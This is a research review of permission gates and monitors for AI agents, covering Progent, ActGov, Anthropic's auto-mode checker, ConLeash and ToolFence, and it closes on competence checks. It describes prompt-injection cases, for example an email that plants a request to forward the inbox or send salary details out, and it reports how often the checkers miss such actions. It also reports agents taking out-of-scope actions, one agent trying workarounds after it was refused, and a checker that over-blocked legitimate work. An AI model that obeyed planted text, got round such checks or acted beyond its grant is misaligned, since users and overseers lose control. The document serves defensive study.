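Fixed rules suit an agent that does the same task every day, such as paying invoices. But a general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and nobody can write all of them in advance. In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision adds a permission.

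When the model proposes a new policy, the program checks whether it allows any tool call that the current policy does not. The program uses an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the new policy allows no additional calls, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

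1. The first policy allows the agent to search for that email and nothing else.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes to add tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posts to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
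4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver reports a wider policy, and the approver can refuse.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews *Progent*, among other systems, and objects that text planted in a tool's output may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents the rules from being relaxed without approval. But whoever approves the revisions still has to tell the request in step 2 from the one in step 4, even though both come from the text of an email.

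On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection, from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user, so the low rates came from the model-written rules alone. Without any revisions, the first policy reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

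Progent does not address attacks that stay within the task's permissions. For example, an attacker might trick a shopping agent into preferring one product among several the user would accept.

### ActGov: a model that reports facts and does not decide

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, fix the rules before the agent starts work. There are three layers:

- A task permission covers the tools and resources that the user's request requires.
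- Hard invariants apply to every task. One forbids outbound network actions that derive from planted content.
- Procedural obligations set conditions for doubtful cases, such as a payment whose account number has an uncertain origin.

The rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call. Ordinary code establishes some of them, such as whether the task permits the tool. A language model establishes the others by choosing from a short list of answers, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. The model does not decide whether the call may run, so planted text cannot persuade it to grant permission, although the text could still mislead it about a fact.

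A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of earlier failures. A solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the draft rules would violate a stated safety requirement, and administrators review the result.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent must often follow legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring planted ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

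| Model | No defence | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7 | 15.0 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0 | 20.0 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7 | 21.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7 | 3.3 | 43.3 |

Attacks succeeded in 4 to 11 per cent of runs without a defence, in 1 to 3 per cent with Progent and in less than 1 per cent with ActGov. No attacks succeeded with CaMeL, but the agent completed none of the tasks. Progent did much better on AgentDojo, where a request usually determines what the agent has to do. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 81.6 per cent of tasks under Progent and 75.5 per cent under ActGov.

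The comparison somewhat favours ActGov because its rules were refined over ten rounds with GPT-5.5 and human review, using half of each benchmark's attack cases, while Progent wrote new rules for each task. When Zhang and colleagues skipped human review and used fewer rounds, ActGov with DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 28 to 53 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks, depending on which model drafted the rules.

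### When blocking a call helps the agent succeed

In these experiments, rules either reduced the agent's performance on ordinary work or left it unchanged. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that rules improved performance on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

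The researchers added four short programs, each of which reads a proposed call and the current database before anything changes. They block:

- cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments rule out;
- baggage changes that misprice or wrongly remove bags;
- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent has not yet read.

If a program blocks a call, it tells the agent why, and the agent can plan again.

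With GPT-4o mini, the programs blocked 132 calls, in 83 of 250 trials. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where the programs blocked something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. The 5-point rise on the other 24 tasks could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26 per cent of tasks in all five trials, up from 8 per cent. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

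Compliance and success rose together because a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that should have been kept, also prevented the agent from finishing the task correctly. The database already contained the facts needed to apply the policy, so short programs could apply it more reliably than the model did. In one task, a user lied about a booking to get it cancelled. The agent completed this task in all 16 runs with the programs and in at most one of 16 without them.

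Some of the gain may come from the explanations rather than the blocks, since each refusal includes the rule the agent broke. Reddy and colleagues also tested the programs on the same tasks they used to write them. A similar set of programs brought no improvement on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools enforce the rules themselves by returning an error for a forbidden call.

### Rules nobody wrote

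If no rule covers a situation, the engine applies its default. If the default is to allow, unsafe actions that no rule covers go through. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples, and the rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs. Some of the failures occurred because a rule against deleting configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. In the driving tests, o1's rules prevented five of the eight violations. One rule limited speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane.

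When the default is to deny, a missing rule blocks a legitimate action. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn using rules developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 60 per cent under rules developed for AgentDyn. Using the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo reduced completion from 75.5 to 22.4 per cent. A company that gives its agent new tools can expect a similar loss until it extends the rules.

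### Tools that do more than their names suggest

A rule that allows a tool called "write file" relies on the tool only writing files. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give an example of one that also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description does not mention. On a secret software project, even file sizes may be confidential. Names can also mislead by imitation. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

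Adam and colleagues propose to derive a tool's effects from its code:

1. An analysis program traces every path through the tool's code and lists the effects it could have, such as writing a file or opening a network connection.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, a piece of code that checks the actual file path or web address against a policy at the moment of use.
3. The analysis program runs again to confirm that the developer wrapped every effect and that nothing in the tool can alter the policy on its way to the sandbox.
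4. When the agent calls the tool, the user's own software compares the list of effects with the current policy. It then blocks the call or sends it on with limits for the sandboxes.

The sandboxes are necessary because code analysis cannot predict which file the agent will name in a call. A tool that could write anywhere would fail a policy that allows writing in only one folder, even if the agent used only that folder.

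The researchers tested a prototype on three programming scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis without the sandboxes was right in five and wrongly blocked a legitimate file change in the sixth. A single sandbox around the whole tool server, with one fixed policy, was right in three, the same as no protection.

Six cases show how the method works but are too few to show how often it would fail. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and the same analysis is harder in Python and JavaScript, which many agent tools use. The prototype also cannot trace what a tool does through a shell command, a database or a web service. Because a tool may change after somebody has checked it, Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a particular version of the tool and reviewing the rules whenever it changes.

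### Arguments that do not tell the whole story

A tool call's arguments may look the same whether the action is right or wrong. In one scenario that Adam and colleagues tested, a developer asks an agent to publish a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The command is harmless if the project's settings file contains only debugging options, but leaks a secret if it contains the key to a cloud service. A rule that checks only the command has to treat these two cases the same way.

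The engine can look up more facts, but only those it can reach from where it runs. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A rule attached to the email tool can detect the outside recipient, but it cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. The email service receives valid credentials. A check inside the program that coordinates the agent can trace the request to the invitation, but a helper agent might reach the email tool without passing through this check. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a secure system needs checks in several places.

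No database records what a user meant by "clean up old branches", so the engine has to get that judgement from a person or a model. Surapani and colleagues warn that a rule may then depend on information from the model it is supposed to control. ActGov limits this risk by restricting the model to a fixed set of answers, but if the model wrongly labels an account number as coming from the user, the rule will produce the wrong decision every time. Reddy and colleagues avoid the problem by using only rules that a program can evaluate from the database, which excludes any policy that requires interpretation.

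### Rules that block ordinary work

A complete rule can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls that their programs blocked with the correct solution to each task. The cancellation program blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage program blocked 42, but the correct solutions required 40 of them. Both programs are deterministic, so the baggage program makes the same mistake every time it receives the same call.

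Vague instructions produce blunt rules. Wang and colleagues asked o1 to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, and it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. o1's rule for preventing collisions made a self-driving car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The hand-written rule instead adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

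A correct refusal can also leave the agent stuck. In one airline task, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five trials because it never found a plan the policy allowed.

### Why the decision belongs outside the model

Surapani and colleagues argue that putting the rules in the model's instructions and training it to obey them, though simpler, cannot replace an outside check. A model follows a rule with some probability, while a rule engine applies the rule to every call that reaches it. Nobody can verify how a model will respond to everything an attacker might write. A model also leaves no record that it made a policy decision, which an investigator would need after an accident. Training rewards a measurable substitute for what the designers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the substitute while defeating its purpose. The limit on what an agent may do should therefore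 not depend on the model being trained.

The airline tests support the first reason. Both models were given the policy, but the programs still had to block calls from GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250 trials.

Surapani and colleagues concede that training is useful. Models trained to put an operator's instructions above a user's, and both above text from third parties, propose fewer unauthorised actions, so the outside check has less to catch. Shi and colleagues tested the two defences together on AgentDojo. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 4.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.3 per cent with it. The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 63 per cent without Progent and 6 per cent with it.

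The separation is incomplete in practice because Progent relies on a model to write its rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that letting a model set the limits on its own authority is circular, because anyone who manipulates the model while it writes the rules can obtain wider permissions from the start. Progent's model writes the first policy before it sees any tool output, which keeps out instructions planted in emails and web pages. But it reads the tools' descriptions, where a malicious developer could plant instructions.

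## How well do people and models judge whether an action is authorised?

The invoice company cannot write a rule to decide whether "pay the usual suppliers before the holidays" covers a firm it last paid two years ago, because the answer depends on what the user meant. The proposed call alone is often not enough to decide either. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test made of pairs of runs that end in an identical call, which only one run in each pair had authority to make. Three models that saw only the tool's name, target and parameters scored near zero on the pairs where the runs differed in the scope someone had delegated.

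Someone therefore has to compare the call with the request, and often the user does this by answering a prompt before the action runs. The alternative is a permission checker, a second language model that reads the request and the proposed call and decides in the user's place. Checkers are replacing prompts, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions of Claude Code now start with Anthropic's checker switched on under every plan.

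### People at the approval prompt

Users should be better judges than models because they know what they meant, but an agent can ask them dozens or hundreds of questions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands that a careful reader would also approve, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents for a whole piece of work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

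People who see too many permission prompts start approving them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. To measure its effect, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change with the length of the session.

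The testers and the checker made very different numbers of errors, but their strengths were not complementary. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that 11 per cent of the commands would still have gone through. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

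People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Those who approved every action individually stopped about 60 per cent of the 7. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers received 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and those who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45 per cent of the unsafe ones. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were common in these two. Anthropic's study had one bad request in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use.

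Many users stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working on users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

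Users don't necessarily want everything they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline. In that case, a system that learned its permissions from past approvals would allow actions that users had approved only because they were tired or rushed.

### Prompts that show what an action would do

Some of the fault lies with the prompt. In 31 of the 290 reports, the user approved something that the prompt did not explain. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

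Hossain and colleagues give a harder example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the approval prompt looks wrong. To see the problem, the user would have to remember the restriction and know how the agent made the file.

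The researchers compared four prompts, with 20 volunteers for each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
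| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the statement in the last row is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and the agent is about to send it to the auditor, with no mention of a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the best prompt, volunteers still approved 29 of the 120 unsafe requests and took twice as long over each decision as with the ordinary one. Someone who already skims prompts is unlikely to spend half a minute on each one, so a gate could use such prompts only if they appeared much less often.

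### Anthropic's two-stage checker

Anthropic built its checker, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, to reduce the number of prompts. A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules allow reading, searching and edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests, work handed to other agents and most other actions go to the checker.
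2. A language model answers with a single yes or no whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again, but reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the refusal and the reason, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.
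5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is present, the program ends the run.

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for each stage. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls from Anthropic employees' work. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent, or about 40 calls, but raised the miss rate on the 52 overeager actions in the test set from 6.6 to 17 per cent, or about nine actions. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

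Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the checker. It also withholds tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers plant instructions there. As a result, the checker cannot trace where a detail came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent names job abc123, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up.

Anthropic tried giving the checker other combinations of information. Adding the agent's prose and the tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic had begun to supply selected facts instead of raw output. For example, the checker receives the current state of the code repository before a command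 that could discard unsaved work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the checker took this as consent to a forced overwrite of the code's history. Anthropic reports that it found no change to the checker's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. It has since made the checker disregard consent for a few kinds of action. For example, the checker is meant never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

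A refusal also works only if the agent complies with it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

### Ordinary commands on the wrong target

Anthropic's results look much worse when the command is routine and only its target is wrong. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks they had written, in which a user clearly asks for an action, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, but does not say exactly which files or jobs. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, partly because the agents made 93 of their 253 changes by editing files in the project folder, and those changes never reached the checker. Among the 160 actions the checker did judge,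 it missed 70 per cent of those out of scope and blocked 32 per cent of the legitimate ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The table shows their results alongside Anthropic's.

| Test | Actions that the checker should have stopped | Let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
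|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | 31% of 49 |

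A checker can stop 89 per cent of dangerous commands in one study and miss more than half of the out-of-scope actions in another because the tasks are different. The planted commands in the first study were plainly dangerous, so the checker could reject them without knowing much about what the user wanted. In Yang et al.'s tasks, for example, a command to delete an old experiment file looks the same whether the file belongs to the user, which makes deleting it right, or to a colleague, which makes it wrong.

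Anthropic's 52 overeager actions may also be easier to judge than average. An employee refused each one or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

On the ambiguous tasks, a block was weak evidence of whether an action was authorised. Codex's checker stopped 7 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and 10 per cent of the legitimate ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates in any of the products, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest one. Each product judged its own agent's actions, so the figures cannot be used to rank the products.

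None of these studies measured how often each kind of action arises in practice. Anthropic's closest evidence comes from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

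Yang and colleagues then tested two remedies on the same recorded actions. The first was to use a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

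The other remedy was to give the checker more information. The researchers tested this with nine models, all using the same checking procedure. Misses averaged 58 per cent with the usual inputs, 62 per cent when the checker also received tool outputs, and 59 per cent when it received the owner and status of each target as well. However, false blocks fell from 25 to 16 per cent.

### When nobody has stated the rule

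Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to incomplete requests. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any tool output stated the rule that made the action wrong. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user never says so. Even a checker that learns a file belongs to a colleague therefore has no reason to think ownership matters.

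The miss rates reflect both how vaguely people give instructions and how readily checkers resolve the vagueness in the agent's favour. The checkers could not apply a rule they had never heard, so their reasoning was not at fault. But a human assistant who was unsure whose files to delete could ask, and the checkers mostly approved the actions instead.

The researchers next added one sentence stating the scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to alex and to the login component. They then resubmitted the same actions.

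| Product | Misses without the rule | Misses with the rule | False blocks without the rule | False blocks with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex has a range because the researchers ran that comparison twice. The first column differs from the earlier table because the checkers do not always give the same answer to the same case. A more cautious checker would have had fewer misses but more false blocks. Stating the rule reduced both, although the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

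Once the rule was explicit, showing the checker more information helped. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. The common checking procedure missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope cancellations when it could not see tool outputs, and 4 per cent when it could. Withholding tool outputs, as Anthropic does to keep out planted instructions, can therefore make a checker miss many more violations. Yang and colleagues put no planted instructions in the checkers' input, so their test does not measure the security risk of showing the outputs.

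Some of Codex's remaining errors came instead from how it combines authorisation and risk, which its checker rates separately for each action. In one run with the scope stated, the checker gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. It approved these 16 despite having correctly judged that the user had not authorised them. A company that wants its limits enforced would have to make a low authorisation rating enough on its own to block an action.

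Stating the scope also changed what the agents proposed. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the rules included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex and from 21 to 49 per cent for Qwen Code. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts, and the share of Claude Code's runs with an out-of-scope action rose from zero to 17.1 per cent.

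These experiments show how much a complete and correct statement of scope can help. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, whereas real users forget things and make mistakes. Even good information about authority does not make models reliable. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, not as separate checkers, on 135 pairs of scenarios. A model passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly. The models passed 5.8 per cent of the pairs when they had no information about who had authority for what, and 49 per cent when they had the source of each tool result and a list of the user's permissions. Even with that information, they failed 37 per cent of the requests that the user was entitled to make.

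### Getting the scope from the user

The simplest way to get the missing rules is to ask users to write them. In Yan's study, one group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was working. This group stopped only about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when prompted.

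The categories were probably too broad for a firm answer. Hardly anyone can say in advance whether an agent may spend money, because the answer depends on the purchase. The statements that worked for Yang and colleagues were specific to one task.

ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe, collects narrower rules from the prompts themselves. Suppose an agent wants to search a file for prices. An ordinary prompt offers to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" would later let the agent search the user's whole home folder. ConLeash also offers intermediate choices, such as searches within the sales folder. It handles each call as follows:

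1. A language model describes the call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete.
2. An ordinary program compares these properties with the permissions the user has already given. If every property falls within one of them, the call runs.
3. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers permissions of different breadth. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls.

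Users can also state prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash turns these into rules that override every permission. It tracks sensitive data as the agent works, so a rule still applies to a file after the agent compresses it.

The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By their count, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had previously approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them and Claude Code's auto mode flagged 6. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions and does not record the limits of earlier approvals, so this is not a fair measure of it. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, but in one session an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as a routine file operation.

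Before trying ConLeash, 13 of 16 participants in a user study said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With ConLeash, they chose a lasting permission in 46 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13 per cent under ordinary prompts. Some of those clicks may have been just as hasty, but they granted access only to a folder, rather than to everything the tool could reach. ConLeash depends on a model to describe each call correctly, and the description takes nearly five seconds unless the system has stored the answer. It cannot express a permission that lasts only for today, and it failed to turn 3 of the participants' 48 prohibitions into rules because they were vague requests such as "don't touch my photos".

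*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) determines the scope of authorisation from the user's request, so it does not need to question the user. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a list of permissions, using only the request and vetted tool descriptions. Each permission specifies a tool, how often the agent may use it, and where every sensitive argument must come from. If a user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars to BillPay, the permission covers one payment of exactly that amount to that recipient. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the list, and would block a payment to anyone else or a second payment to BillPay.

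A list of permissions written in advance will leave out some steps that the task needs. When the agent proposes one of these steps, a separate model decides whether the request requires it and can add a permission as narrow as the others. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it as usual. The model therefore judges only missing permissions, whereas Anthropic's checker judges every action that the fixed rules do not settle.

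Agents using Qwen3-max completed 64.3 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 per cent without it. Runs took 1.6 times as long with ToolFence and 13 times as long with CaMeL. In tests with planted instructions, ToolFence let through no more attacks than any other defence tested. Its reviewing model can still grant too much when false records make a harmful step look necessary for the job. The method also relies on the user's request being sound. In one test case, the request gave an attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so ToolFence had no basis for blocking the action.

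The invoice company's requests rarely contain the amounts, because the agent is supposed to find them. In these cases, ToolFence can require an argument to match a value that a particular tool returned. If the company's scanning software reads the handwritten invoice as 1,400 euros and the agent proposes to pay 4,400, ToolFence blocks the payment. If the scanning software itself reads 4,400, the values match and ToolFence lets the payment through.

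## How can a system tell that a task lies outside its competence?

When an agent misreads a handwritten invoice for 1,400 euros as 4,400, nobody at the company knows the right amount yet, so a competence check has to rely on indirect evidence that the agent may be wrong. The check can compare the invoice with a written list of conditions in which the agent works well, measure how closely the invoice resembles earlier ones, or ask the agent how confident it is.

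### Written operating conditions

Engineers who build automated vehicles list the conditions in which a vehicle can safely drive itself, called its operational design domain. The list typically covers road geometry, weather and time of day, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025). When the vehicle can no longer meet the requirements, it must do less or move to a lower-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside. The list was originally a description for people deciding where to use a vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned it into something a vehicle checks as it drives, so that it can react before it reaches a limit.

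*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list for a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. The aircraft must be inside an approach cone, whose limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and a bank angle of no more than 10 degrees. A monitor checks the aircraft's position before the neural network receives the image. Engineers can verify the monitor, unlike the network, because it only compares measured numbers with fixed limits.

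The researchers' data included the aircraft's position but not the weather, so their monitor could check only one item on the list, whether the aircraft was inside the cone. When they added fog, blur or noise to test images, the monitor could not detect the change because the recorded position stayed the same. The training data did not fit the list either, since only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images came from inside the cone.

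*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents in banks. A profile is a written claim that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary specifies how much the agent does without a person, its operating domain, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. An agent that meets something outside its domain should halt, refuse or escalate. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to handle margin calls. If an agent carries on instead, the claim is false, and testers can try to trigger such failures with cases near and beyond the boundary.

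A profile applies to one combination of model, tools and credentials, and a new model version can invalidate it. This suits a competence check, because reliability can change when any of the three changes. But the draft relies on the agent to recognise that it has left its domain. An agent that misreads handwriting may also fail to recognise that the handwriting is a problem, so a gate should test the conditions without relying on the agent's judgement where possible.

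*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer to check whether a task lies outside a system's competence. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. Before the robot moves, the layer estimates the state of the building and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether that state is within the operating domain. A dim corridor is still inside the domain, but the layer limits the robot's speed there. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit.

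The operating domain has five parts: physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, rules about authority, and social norms such as privacy. The last two mostly concern permission. A robot may be able to enter a room that is closed to it, so when a check against this domain returns "no", the operator can't tell whether the robot lacks skill or permission. The verdict is also only as accurate as the estimate it relies on.

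For the invoice agent, a list limited to competence might look like this:

| Condition | How the gate tests it | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every amount and account number is typed | An image classifier separate from the agent looks for handwriting | A clerk takes the invoice |
| All amounts are in one currency | Scanning software lists every currency name and symbol | A clerk takes the invoice |
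| The scan has at least 300 dots per inch | The gate reads the resolution from the file | The company asks the supplier for a better copy |
| The file contains no text that is invisible on the page | Scanning software compares the file's text with the page image | Security staff examine the file |
| The model, tools and scanning software are the versions the company tested | The gate reads the configuration record | All payments stop until the company has tested the new versions |

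The approved supplier list and the 5,000-euro limit are missing because they belong to the permission check. The gate can test the resolution and the software versions exactly, but the handwriting classifier is itself a learned model, so it will make mistakes.

The list also leaves out anything its author didn't think of. Suppose every supplier in the company's tests wrote twelve hundred euros as 1,200.00, and a new supplier writes 1.200,00. The new invoice meets every condition, but the agent may still read it as one euro and twenty cents.

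### Inputs unlike earlier ones

A statistical detector learns from examples what ordinary inputs look like and scores each new input by how unusual it is, so nobody has to foresee what might be different. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

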